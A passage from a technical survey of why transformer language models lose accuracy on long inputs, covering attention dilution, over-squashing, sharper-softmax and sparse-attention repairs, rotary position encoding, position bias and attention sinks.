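In a context of a million tokens, an attention head can give the right token the highest score and still take 99.99 percent of its output from other tokens. If a system kept only the highest-scoring tokens, the right token's score would not need to exceed the others by as much.

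The two requirements become one when the scores vary enough. Yang (2026), in *Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts*, analyses heads with normally distributed tokens and shows that a few keys hold a fixed fraction of the attention only if the strength of the scores grows in proportion to √(2 ln N). In the example above, the standard deviation would have to rise from 1 to about 3.7 at a thousand tokens and 5.3 at a million. Above those values, the highest-scoring token tends to take a large share of the attention. This helps only if it is the right token, and larger scores magnify accidental matches as much as real ones.

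Other analyses find different growth rates. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) place the keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions and ask how much a head must multiply its scores to single out the few keys nearest to the query. As the text grows, more keys land close to the query and the gaps between them narrow, so the multiplier has to grow as N^(2/(d − 1)). A text 100 times as long needs a multiplier 10 times as large in 5 dimensions, but only about 15 percent larger in 65 dimensions. Bruno and colleagues argue that the logarithm, its square root and the power law don't contradict one another, because each describes a different arrangement of competing scores. They also confirm that without such a multiplier, a key with a constant lead gets a share of attention proportional to 1/N.

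### What reaches the last token

Barbero and colleagues derived a limit on how much an earlier token can influence the last token's final vector. Under this limit, early tokens have an advantage because the causal mask leaves them more routes through the layers. In a text of five tokens and a model with three layers, the first token has 15 routes to the last token's final vector, while the last token has one. They call the resulting loss of information over-squashing, a term from the study of networks that pass messages along graphs.

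Suppose a two-layer model attends equally to every token the mask allows, and neither layer passes any token's vector on unchanged. With 1,000 tokens, the first token then makes up 0.0075 of the last token's final vector, the 500th about 0.0007 and the last 0.000001. With 100,000 tokens, the first token's share falls to 0.00012. A fact on page 1 therefore fades because each route from it to the final vector carries a small share, even though it has more routes than anything after it. In real models, each layer also passes on the last token's own vector, which protects that token much better than this example suggests.

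Over-squashing can cause a model to represent two different texts almost identically. Barbero and colleagues prove that if position information fades with distance, the final vectors of a text and a copy with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the text grows. They call this representational collapse, and rounding makes it a practical problem. A head that averages 1,000 ones and a single zero returns 0.999. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and the zero has no effect on the result.

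In Gemma 7B, once a string of 1s reached about 50 digits, adding another 1 barely changed the final vector, and the difference was close to the limit of the number format's precision. Varying the digits delayed this effect, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. Counting is especially vulnerable because averaging ten 1s gives the same result as averaging a hundred. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to add up or count long strings of 1s, it often answered 100, which suggests a guess at a familiar number.

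*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors for the last token. The network's output depends so smoothly on its parameters that two prompts can share a vector only for a negligibly small set of parameter values, which random initialization and training almost surely avoid. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts gave the same vector.

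The two results are compatible, because vectors can be different and still extremely close. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof assumes exact arithmetic, and they name quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, as a way to make different texts produce the same vector. Their result shows that a transformer doesn't have to erase parts of a long text. But a model can use a difference in the tenth decimal place only if later computation can detect it.

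### How much a small share can carry

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, show that later computation can sometimes compensate for a shrinking share of attention. They set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it reports whether the first symbol of a string is a one. The signal reaching its output is half the share given by the formula at the start of this section, positive for a one and negative for a zero. The signal shrinks with length but never changes sign, so the network always answers correctly, though its confidence approaches 50 percent. Adding layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed variance, restores the confidence. In its pure form, this step makes confidence independent of length, but actual software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes confidence decline slowly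 again as the string grows.

In that network, the other symbols contribute exactly zero to the part of the vector that carries the answer, whereas in real networks reading ordinary text, the other tokens' values add noise. If these values are independent, average zero and are typically as large as the relevant one, they partly cancel. The noise then grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and the ratio of signal to noise is e^C / √(N − 1). With a lead of 5, this ratio is 4.7 at 1,000 tokens and 0.47 at 100,000. Signal and noise are equal when the lead is half of ln N. At a million tokens, that is a lead of 6.9, which gives the relevant token only 0.001 of the attention. A model therefore doesn't need to give the relevant token half of its attention. However, real values are not independent, and hundreds of passages on one topic can push the output in the same direction.

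Additional heads can reduce the noise if their noise comes from different tokens. Yang makes this point about queries within one head. If ten queries each select one key, averaging their outputs reduces the noise when the keys are different, because the ten values are independent, but not when all ten select the same key. The same should hold across heads, so adding heads with similar matching errors would do little to reduce the noise.

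Layers can divide up the search. For example, a million tokens can be treated as 1,000 blocks of 1,000. If one layer gathers each block's important content in the block's last token, and a later layer selects a block, the target needs a lead of only 6.9 at each step to get half of the attention, compared with 13.8 in a single step. But if the question comes after the blocks, the first step has to select the important content without access to the question. The context's last token can also use what it gathers in early layers to form a more precise query in later ones. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that because layers pass vectors on, spread-out attention in one head doesn't force attention in later heads to spread out, although the lemma still applies to all of them in the limit.

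Larger scores sharpen attention, but this causes problems in training. Mudarisov and colleagues show that the sharper the softmax, the more a tiny change in the scores can alter the shares, which makes training less stable. According to Veličković and colleagues, sharp attention also requires large weights, which encourage a model to fit its training data too closely, making it more likely that the wrong item gets the highest score on new inputs.

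Retrieval results from 2026 show that these obstacles are not decisive at current lengths. GPT-6 Astra could not score near-perfectly on MRCR if dilution prevented it from finding one passage among a million tokens. The scores aren't enough to determine how it does this. Some of its heads may reach leads of 14 or more, which the spread in the smaller 2024 Gemma would just allow, or later layers may be able to use small shares. It may also use a softmax that sharpens with length, or sparse attention, which gives most tokens a share of exactly zero. Whatever the mechanism, retrieval in the best models no longer fits the claim by Mohsin and colleagues that the need for a logarithmically growing lead helps keep usable context far below its nominal size.

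A larger lead helps less when much of the text is relevant. If a head has to attend equally to 1,000 tokens, each can receive at most a thousandth of its attention, even if the head ignores everything else. Mudarisov and colleagues examined this in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by measuring how far the combined vector of a head's top tokens lay from the remaining tokens. Once the top group made up about 6 percent of the text, they could not distinguish these distances from those expected for a randomly chosen group. The same effect could contribute to the decline in state tracking, since each relevant change would receive less attention as their number grew, but Yen and colleagues did not measure attention.

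## Changing the softmax and attending to fewer tokens

If dilution causes part of the decline on long inputs, sharpening a model's attention should recover some of the lost performance. Methods that sharpen attention can therefore test this explanation as well as improve the model. Some multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text, while others remove most of the competing tokens.

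### Scores that grow with the text

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s ln N before the softmax, where N is the number of tokens and s is a number that each head learns. The exponential of a score then becomes a power of N. A token that leads N − 1 equal competitors by C gets

share = N^(sC) / (N^(sC) + N − 1)

| Tokens (N) | Share if sC = 0.8 | Share if sC = 1 | Share if sC = 1.2 |
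|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

A lead of more than 1/s is now enough at any length, and the token's share of attention rises as the text grows. The dispersion lemma no longer applies, because the scores don't stay within fixed limits.

Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by experiment, training a 162-million-parameter model to learn a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then trained models of the same size with the ordinary softmax and with Scalable-Softmax, and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number hidden in longer texts. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the Scalable-Softmax model still found the number fairly reliably at about ten times its training length. At 8,000 tokens,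 no head in the ordinary model gave the number much attention. Switching an ordinary model to Scalable-Softmax after training helped only partly and worsened its predictions on short texts.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution. Nakanishi also slowed the rotations in every model's position encoding at test time, without retraining, and this hurt the ordinary model even on short texts. Some of Scalable-Softmax's advantage may therefore come from being less affected by that change.

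### Too little and too much sharpening

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, worked out what happens when the multiplier is too small or too large. In their simplest model, each token uses the same vector as its query, key and value, and every pair of tokens has the same similarity ρ, between 0 and 1. If the multiplier is γ ln N, the model's behaviour changes abruptly at γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

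Below that threshold, each token spreads its attention almost equally over a long text. The outputs all approach the same average, except for what the layer passes on unchanged, and the training signal through attention fades. Above the threshold, each token attends only to itself, so the layer moves no information between tokens. In this model, a token's lead over the others is 1 − ρ, so the threshold is the same condition as sC = 1 in the table above.

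When similarities between tokens vary, there can be a middle range of multipliers for which each token attends to a small set of relevant ones. The limits of this range depend on how similar the tokens are, so one multiplier is unlikely to suit every head. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn its own multiplier and found that the heads' curves differed greatly and that a plain logarithm fit many of them poorly.

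Some published models and methods already sharpen attention as the context gets longer. Chen and colleagues list the original Qwen models, which use a factor proportional to ln N, and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, whose factor they give as (ln N)².

### Giving tokens a share of exactly zero

Entmax is a family of functions that can replace the softmax and give low-scoring tokens no attention at all:

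share: aᵢ = max((α − 1)sᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ takes the value that makes the shares sum to one. The setting α controls how readily shares become zero, and the function approaches the softmax as α approaches 1. In the earlier example "Anna sold her", the scores were 2, 0 and 1. With α = 1.5, τ is about 0.09, and any token that scores below about 0.18 gets no attention. "Anna" receives 0.83 of the attention, "her" 0.17 and "sold" zero. Adding a million tokens with a score of 0 would not change these shares.

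In the contract example, where all the other tokens score the same, a lead of 2 gives the tenant's name all of the attention at any length. Under the softmax, the lead needed keeps growing with the length of the text. Real scores vary, however, and a longer text contains more high ones, so a fixed α can keep too many tokens or discard some that matter. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combined entmax with a multiplier that depends on the length of the text and that each head adjusts for each query.

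The models had 420 million parameters and were trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens. On a simple needle test at 16,000 tokens, the softmax model found 0.8 percent of the needles, plain entmax 1.2 percent, Scalable-Softmax 75.2 percent, and the combination of entmax and scaling 97.4 percent. At that length, entmax's exact zeros hardly helped on their own, but scaling the scores made a large difference with either function. On a harder needle test, even the combination succeeded only 25.4 percent of the time at 8,000 tokens.

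### Selecting blocks

Entmax needs every token's score before it can set any share to zero, so it saves little computation. Top-k selection applies the softmax only to the k highest-scoring tokens. If k is 256, a token needs a score about 5.5 higher than those of the other selected tokens to get half of the attention, however long the text is. But its lead over them is smaller than its lead over the text as a whole, because they score higher than the tokens left out.

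To avoid scoring every token, many systems divide the text into blocks of, for example, 64 tokens and compute a summary key for each block. They compare each query with the summary keys, then let it attend only to tokens in the highest-scoring blocks. If the summary key is a plain average, a single matching token among 64 raises the block's score by only 1/64 of that token's score advantage over the others. This dilution can cause the system to skip the block, which excludes the relevant token before the softmax is applied.

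*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a block method that learns its summaries and selects blocks with entmax, so the number of blocks varies with the query. Smaller blocks worked better on RULER with inputs of 16,000 tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 84.7 percent with blocks of 16 tokens and 74.5 percent with blocks of 128, although it skipped about three quarters of the text in both cases.

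Dilution can also return when a system combines several heads. In many models, a group of heads shares the same keys and values, and for efficiency they all attend to the same blocks. Two earlier methods, NSA and InfLLM-V2, choose these blocks by applying the softmax to each head's block scores, averaging the resulting shares across the group, and keeping the top blocks. Each head's shares spread out as the number of blocks grows, and averaging cannot concentrate them again. Huang and colleagues prove that the entropy of the average, a measure of how widely the shares are spread, grows as fast as that of a uniform distribution. DashAttention averages entmax shares instead, so a block with a zero share in every head also has a zero average. The proof that this avoids dilution assumes that the number of selected blocks grows more slowly than the length of the text.

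Top-k selection uses only the order of the shares, and a nearly flat distribution can still give the right block the largest share, so the proof doesn't establish that the older methods choose the wrong blocks. In the experiments, though, DashAttention did choose better. The table shows RULER scores for the 8-billion-parameter models at 16,000 tokens, with the three sparse methods skipping about three quarters of the text.

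| Attention | Average over 13 tasks | Hardest multi-key needle task |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 85.3 | 96 |
| DashAttention | 83.6 | 86 |
| InfLLM-V2 | 78.9 | 52 |
| NSA | 55.0 | 12 |

None of the sparse methods beat full attention on average. The models had trained on inputs of 16,000 tokens, so this experiment does not show whether attending to fewer tokens helps on texts longer than those in training.

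### Finding one document among ten thousand

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested repairs at about a million tokens. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, and answer a query with the code of the right document. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000. Tokens in a document attend only to that document, and position numbering restarts at each document. A larger collection therefore doesn't expose the model to unfamiliar positions, which rules out one common alternative explanation for failure.

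On web search queries from the MS MARCO dataset, the model chose the right document 95.8 percent of the time among 500 documents and 0.2 percent among 10,000. Part of this drop occurred because larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one, which makes the task harder. A conventional retriever built from the same base model, which compares the query with one vector per document, fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. The 20-point gap between the two at 10,000 documents is therefore a better guide to what attention lost than the model's whole drop.

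Gollapudi and colleagues then examined the layer in which the model settles on the first digit of the code. In the six heads that carry the retrieval signal, the right document's median attention share fell from 0.82 to 0.0018 as the collection grew, which reduces its odds against the rest by a factor of about 2,800. A factor of 20 comes from having 20 times as many documents, and the remaining factor of 140 arises because the right document's score fell relative to the others.

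That fall probably begins in earlier layers. The right document's keys barely depend on the rest of the collection, so the query must have changed. The query contains information that earlier layers gathered from all the documents, and dilution in those layers may have blurred that information. Similar documents could also have pulled the query in the wrong direction, and these measurements do not separate the two effects.

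The researchers tried two main repairs: training the model with Scalable-Softmax, and ranking the documents at layer 16 so that later layers attend only to the top 256. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the largest collections, which had 10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA and about 8,600 for Natural Questions.

| System | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
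| Original model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| With Scalable-Softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| With selection of 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Conventional retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

Both repairs closed most of the gap to the conventional retriever, which is strong evidence that dilution was part of the cause. The evidence from selection is harder to interpret, because cutting the set to 256 documents also returned the later layers to the number the model saw in training. Scalable-Softmax, by contrast, left all 10,000 documents in place. It raised the right document's median share of attention only to 0.019, which is consistent with its partial recovery.

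A third change added a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head attend less to every token. This does not change the ratio between the right document's share of attention and the others', and it raised accuracy on MS MARCO only to 2.5 percent.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without training for the task, dropped from 95.0 to 16.2 percent on the same MS MARCO test. Its result with 10,000 documents is close to the conventional retriever's, so the similar documents may have caused more of the drop than dilution did.

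### Different designs with the same position encoding

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, compared four designs in models with 345 million parameters, trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens with the same position encoding. They also tested the trained full-attention model with its queries multiplied by a factor that grows slowly beyond the training length. The table shows accuracy on a needle test with several similar keys. It also shows the average change in entropy from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and how often, at 64,000 tokens, a block containing the evidence ranked first in at least one layer and group of heads.

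| Design | Accuracy at 8,000 | At 32,000 | At 128,000 | Entropy change | Evidence ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99% | 4% | 0% | 2.64 | – |
| Full attention, scaled queries | 99% | 97% | 48% | 1.31 | – |
| DashAttention | 45% | 1% | 0% | 1.38 | 3.0% |
| NSA | 58% | 10% | 2% | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| HiLS | 91% | 89% | 88% | 0.20 | 95.5% |

Scaling the queries tests dilution more cleanly than the other experiments here, because the model's weights, position encoding and test questions all stayed the same. At 32,000 tokens, multiplying the queries by only about 1.14 raised accuracy from 4 to 97 percent. The model could already match the right key, but its attention was spread slightly too widely to use the match.

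Sharper attention repaired most of the retrieval loss but only a small part of the loss on variable tracking, in which the model follows a chain of dependent assignments such as "X2 equals X1". The same change raised variable-tracking accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 5 to 18 percent, well short of the 54 percent at 8,000.

NSA failed for a different reason. It reads a fixed number of blocks, and its entropy hardly changed, so its attention stayed concentrated, but mostly on the wrong blocks. At 64,000 tokens, it rarely ranked the evidence first. HiLS also reads a fixed number of blocks, but it summarizes each with a landmark token and learns during training which blocks to select. It still scored 91 percent on this test at 512,000 tokens. Three of the comparison's four authors also helped develop HiLS, so a replication by another group would help.

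DashAttention's entropy rose considerably even though it is designed to prevent dispersion. Hu and colleagues point out that it can select more blocks as the context grows. This makes the theoretical guarantee less useful in practice, because the guarantee depends on how fast that number grows. However, DashAttention's scores were already low at 8,000 tokens, so length explains only part of its poor results.

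### Lower cost and missed evidence

According to Huang and colleagues, the large deployed models DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 also use selection. A small component called an indexer is trained to predict which earlier positions matter for the current query, and the model attends to a fixed number of the top-ranked ones. Selecting individual positions avoids the problem of block averages, but the indexer adds computation, which is worthwhile mainly in very large models.

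Such designs reduce how much of the KV cache the model reads for each new token. They generally still have to store the whole cache, because a later query may need any part of it. Huang and colleagues report that DashAttention runs up to 3.36 times as fast as full attention when writing, measured in a context of 96,000 tokens with about 94 percent of the blocks skipped. In the setting used for the RULER comparison, 16,000 tokens with three quarters of the blocks skipped, it ran 1.34 times as fast when reading a prompt and 1.54 times as fast when writing. These figures cover only the attention computation, so the speedup of a complete system would be smaller. Skipping about 90 percent of the text also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, from 47.7 percent with full attention to 39.4 percent.

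The main risk of selection is that the model can't use a token it doesn't select, whereas the softmax would have given that token at least a small share of attention that later layers could use. In the document search, the layer-16 ranking left the right document out of the top 256 for 3.8 percent of MS MARCO queries, and no later layer could recover it. A miss is more likely when a question needs several documents. Many designs select again in every layer, which gives the model more chances to find what it missed.

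A fixed limit on how much a model can attend to becomes a serious constraint when much of the text matters. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a small model to copy sequences of 64 tokens while attending to 32 at a time. It copied sequences twice as long almost perfectly but failed completely at 16 times the length. The HiLS models select 32 blocks for each query in a layer. If 1,000 relevant changes are each in a different block, a single selection can include at most 32 of them, however well the model ranks the blocks.

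## How position encoding and the causal mask favour some places

Dilution can weaken a relevant token's influence anywhere in a text, but the token's position also matters. The position encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, and the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the answer than later ones. A model may therefore use the same clause well on one page of a contract and poorly on another.

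### Rotary encoding

Many open language models use rotary encoding, usually abbreviated RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane. Before a head compares a query with a key, RoPE turns each arrow by an angle proportional to its token's position. If both tokens move 100 places further into the text, both arrows turn by the same extra amount and the angle between them stays the same. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score at distance m as a sum of waves, one for each pair:

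S(m) = r₀ cos(mω₀ + φ₀) + r₁ cos(mω₁ + φ₁) + …

ωₙ = B^(−n/h)

The content of the two tokens determines r, the strength of the match in a pair, and φ, the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. The speed of rotation, ω, depends only on the number of pairs h and a constant B called the base. The table shows three of the 64 pairs in a head with vectors of length 128 and a base of 10,000.

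| Pair | Rotation per token | Tokens for a full turn | Turns within 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (n = 0) | 57° | 6 | 652 |
| Middle (n = 32) | 0.57° | 628 | 6.5 |
| Slowest (n = 63) | 0.0066° | 54,000 | 0.075 |

The fast pairs let a head distinguish neighbouring tokens. Some heads in Gemma 7B use them to attend to the current or previous token. The slow pairs hardly change with small shifts in position, so they are better suited to matching by content.

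### Distances that are missing or rare in training

If developers train this model on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair covers less than 8 percent of a turn, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete one. At greater distances, those pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, so the model was not trained to produce sensible scores for them.

The failure can be abrupt. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a full-attention model with RoPE, trained on about 8,000 tokens, found every needle at that length and none at 16,000. When the researchers applied YaRN, which slows the rotations to keep them closer to the familiar range, the model found 99 percent of the needles at 16,000 tokens and 74 percent at 64,000 without retraining. YaRN also sharpens attention, so unfamiliar angles may not account for the whole difference. Scores on variable tracking recovered much less, rising from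 zero to 21 percent at 16,000 tokens, compared with 42 percent at 8,000.

Even within the training length, long distances are rare. A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. If every training text were that long, a quarter of the pairs would be at least 1,024 tokens apart, but many real texts are shorter. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut texts from SlimPajama, a common training collection, at 2,048 tokens and found that fewer than 20 percent of pairs were at least 1,024 tokens apart and fewer than 5 percent were at least 1,536 apart.

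To test whether this matters, they trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on up to 4,096. They regularly measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer texts reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, whereas the other needed about a trillion. But both could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. How often a distance occurred in training predicted a model's range better than the maximum length of its training texts did.

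A question usually comes at the end of an input, so token distances that are rare in training should mainly reduce accuracy on information near the beginning. An and colleagues tested 13 open models and found most failures in the first third of the document. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128,000-token window, performed worse when the needle was more than about 90,000 tokens from the question.

Their repair, STRING, gives distant tokens smaller distances, which are more common in training. In a nine-token example, the distances 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 become 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. STRING then adds a small constant to the shifted part so that the nearest tokens keep the shortest distances. Without further training, it raised scores on the four-needle test by an average of 18 points across seven models. Because the number of competing tokens stayed the same, this result is stronger evidence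 than the training curves that rare distances cause failures.

### Does rotary encoding fail at long range?

More training on long texts would make large distances familiar, but it might not solve a more basic problem, which is that a change of distance alone can reverse which of two keys a head scores higher. This can happen because the score is a sum of waves. In an invented example, a relevant key scores 2 + cos(m) at distance m and an irrelevant one scores 1 − cos(m), where the constants come from slow pairs and the cosines from the fastest pair. At distance 0, the relevant key scores 3 and the irrelevant key 0, but at distance 3 they score 1.01 and 1.99. Over a long text, the irrelevant key scores higher at about a third of all distances.

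*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that such failures become more likely as the context grows. The probability that a head scores a key higher at a far position than at a near one approaches one half, and so does the probability that its ranking of two keys reverses. The score can also stay the same when a key moves or when a different token replaces it. A larger base slows the rotations, which helps the head distinguish tokens but makes positions harder to distinguish.

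The proof fixes a query and a key and considers their scores over many distances. According to Wu, Du and Peng, it assumes that no single pair dominates the score, and its estimates for particular lengths also assume that the pairs' strengths are fairly regular. The result for reversed preferences compares a key with a hypothetical one whose pairs have the same strengths.

A trained model may not meet these conditions. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, so its slowest pair needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. At a distance of 128,000 tokens, a perfect match in that pair loses about 5 percent of its strength. A head that relies mostly on such pairs can keep its scores for the same content stable over that range, but it will be poor at distinguishing neighbouring positions.

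Wu, Du and Peng allow pairs to have unequal strengths, as they do in trained models, and still find a trade-off. For a given preference between two keys, beyond a certain length the head must either reverse its preference too often or respond too weakly to a shift of one token. This length depends on how much of either failure one tolerates, and the limit applies to one comparison in one head. Different heads could in principle specialize in content and position, but Du and colleagues conclude from their experiments that multiple heads and layers are not enough to overcome the problem.

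The balance between fast and slow pairs can greatly affect retrieval accuracy. Wu, Du and Peng multiplied the contribution of the fast pairs by 2.5 in 5 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. On an easy retrieval task with several keys, Llama's accuracy dropped from 98.8 to 27.2 percent, while Qwen's rose from 99 to 100.

Adjusting the fast pairs for each task improved accuracy in just under two thirds of 49 task settings for each model, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These gains are probably inflated, because the researchers tried several adjustments on the same questions and reported the best. Llama's 25-point gain came from three more correct answers out of 12.

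### Why early and recent tokens have an advantage

Early tokens have extra routes through the causal mask, and the advantage this gives them grows with the number of layers. Suppose three tokens attend equally to everything the mask allows, and each layer replaces a token's vector with the average of the vectors it attends to. The first token makes up 0.33 of the last token's vector after one layer, 0.61 after two, 0.79 after three and 0.998 after ten. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study networks of single-head attention layers with bounded weights and no position encoding. They prove that the first token's share of every later vector approaches one as layers are added, regardless of the tokens' content. A sliding window slows the process but leads to the same result.

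This theorem describes a network that only averages, whereas layers in real transformers also pass on the incoming vector. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include this step and find that the first token no longer has to dominate. With a limited number of layers, the mask favours the beginning of the text and the vectors passed on unchanged favour the end. Together with the position encoding, they often produce a U-shaped curve, in which both ends of the text influence the output more than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this calculation predicted the measured influence of each token with an average error about 85 percent lower than that of earlier calculations.

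Rotary encoding can also favour recent text. Wu, Wang and colleagues show that it weakens attention to distant tokens within a layer, which works against the mask's cumulative bias towards early ones. Training adds to the advantage of recent text because short distances between tokens are by far the most common. The strength of these effects varies between models, so the two ends of the U need not be equally high. An and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that most failures came near the beginning, even though the mask alone would favour that position.

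### Attention sinks

The first token often receives far more attention than its content justifies, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. Its heads gave the first token 46.7 percent of their attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text and has no meaning of its own.

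The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention shares sum to one even when no token is useful. The head can avoid mixing irrelevant content into its output by giving most of its attention to a token whose value has little effect. Another explanation is that the model gathers information at the sink and collects it later. Either way, models depend on these tokens. In an earlier experiment, removing the first few tokens from the cache during a long stream of text made predictions far worse, and keeping four of them restored performance.

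The task a model learns also affects the sink. Rizwan and colleagues trained tiny models (about one million parameters) to retrieve a value from a sequence of 96 tokens. Models that also had to predict every next token gave an average of 31.6 percent of their attention to the first token, though the three runs varied widely (45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent). Models that only had to answer the final question gave it 4.9 percent. This fits the idea that sinks arise when heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read.

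A sink takes attention away from the rest of the text, but this does less harm than one might expect from the size of its share. If a sink receives 46.7 percent of the attention, removing it and distributing its share proportionally among the other tokens would multiply each of their shares by about 1.9. Raising the relevant token's score by a little over 0.6 would have a similar effect when that token's share is small. Dilution gets worse as the text grows, but the effect of a sink with a constant share stays the same, so such a sink can't explain a continuing decline. Heads that find something useful may also give the sink much less attention than the average head does.

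Losing an attention sink can do more harm than having one. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer et al., 2026) reports that queries and keys normally form separate clusters, which allows the sink to function. When an input exceeds the training length, RoPE disturbs this separation and the sink works less well. Unfamiliar RoPE angles could therefore cause a model both to miss relevant tokens and to blend in irrelevant ones.

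Gated attention adds a learned gate that can reduce a head's output towards zero, which gives the head another way to contribute nothing. In the 15-billion-parameter model, gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. After the context window was extended, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the ungated model scored 31.7. The gate also changes other parts of the computation, so the higher score may not come from the smaller sink.

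Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from 2026 with a window of one million tokens, uses such gates in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 layers carry information forward in a fixed-size state instead of a growing KV cache. Its developers published benchmark results at a million tokens but did not report measurements of sinks at that length. Rizwan and colleagues described how to make those measurements and decided in advance to count a sink as solved if it stays below 5 percent at every length. So far they have run only their tiny models, on sequences of up to 768 tokens. In those runs, gating had no clear effect on sinks, and the models built like Kimi K3 never learned the retrieval task. It is still unknown whether the new designs remove sinks at a million tokens.

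### "Lost in the Middle" in 2023 and 2026

Liu and colleagues made the U-shaped curve widely known with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models answered well when it was near the beginning or end and worse when it was in the middle.

*Mixing Matters* (2026) describes the ten-document version. Each question comes with one answer document and nine distractors, and the tester writes ten prompts that differ only in the position of the answer document. The length and the competing text stay the same, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the order. The tester also writes two control prompts. One omits the answer document, to show how many questions a model can answer without it, and the other contains only that document.

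*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions per language. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions without extended reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
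| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

With 500 questions, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, so the larger models show little or no effect of position in English. Any uneven pattern, not only a weak middle, can also produce a gap between the best and worst positions. Li and colleagues found that position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

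Other recent results still show the U-shaped pattern. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from given answers instead of writing text. They used the simplest BABILong task, in which one sentence contains the answer, with inputs of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three models did worst when that sentence was near the middle of the input, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4 percent.

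The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues moved the same evidence to different positions, while Duan and colleagues grouped existing examples by where the evidence was, so the examples with evidence in the middle may have been harder for other reasons. A single sentence in a long narrative may also be easier to overlook than a whole document about the subject of the question. But even the newer result comes from inputs that fill less than 2 percent of a million-token window, so it does not show how position affects these models at full length. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores are near-perfect, so it cannot be doing much worse in the middle of the input, at least on that task.

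### Repairs

The earliest fixes changed the rotations. Position interpolation divides every position by a constant, so that a longer text stays within the range of angles used in training. To extend a model from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it divides positions by eight. The slowest pair still covers the same angles, but the fastest turns by only 7 degrees per token instead of 57, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN reduces this problem by slowing mainly the slow pairs.

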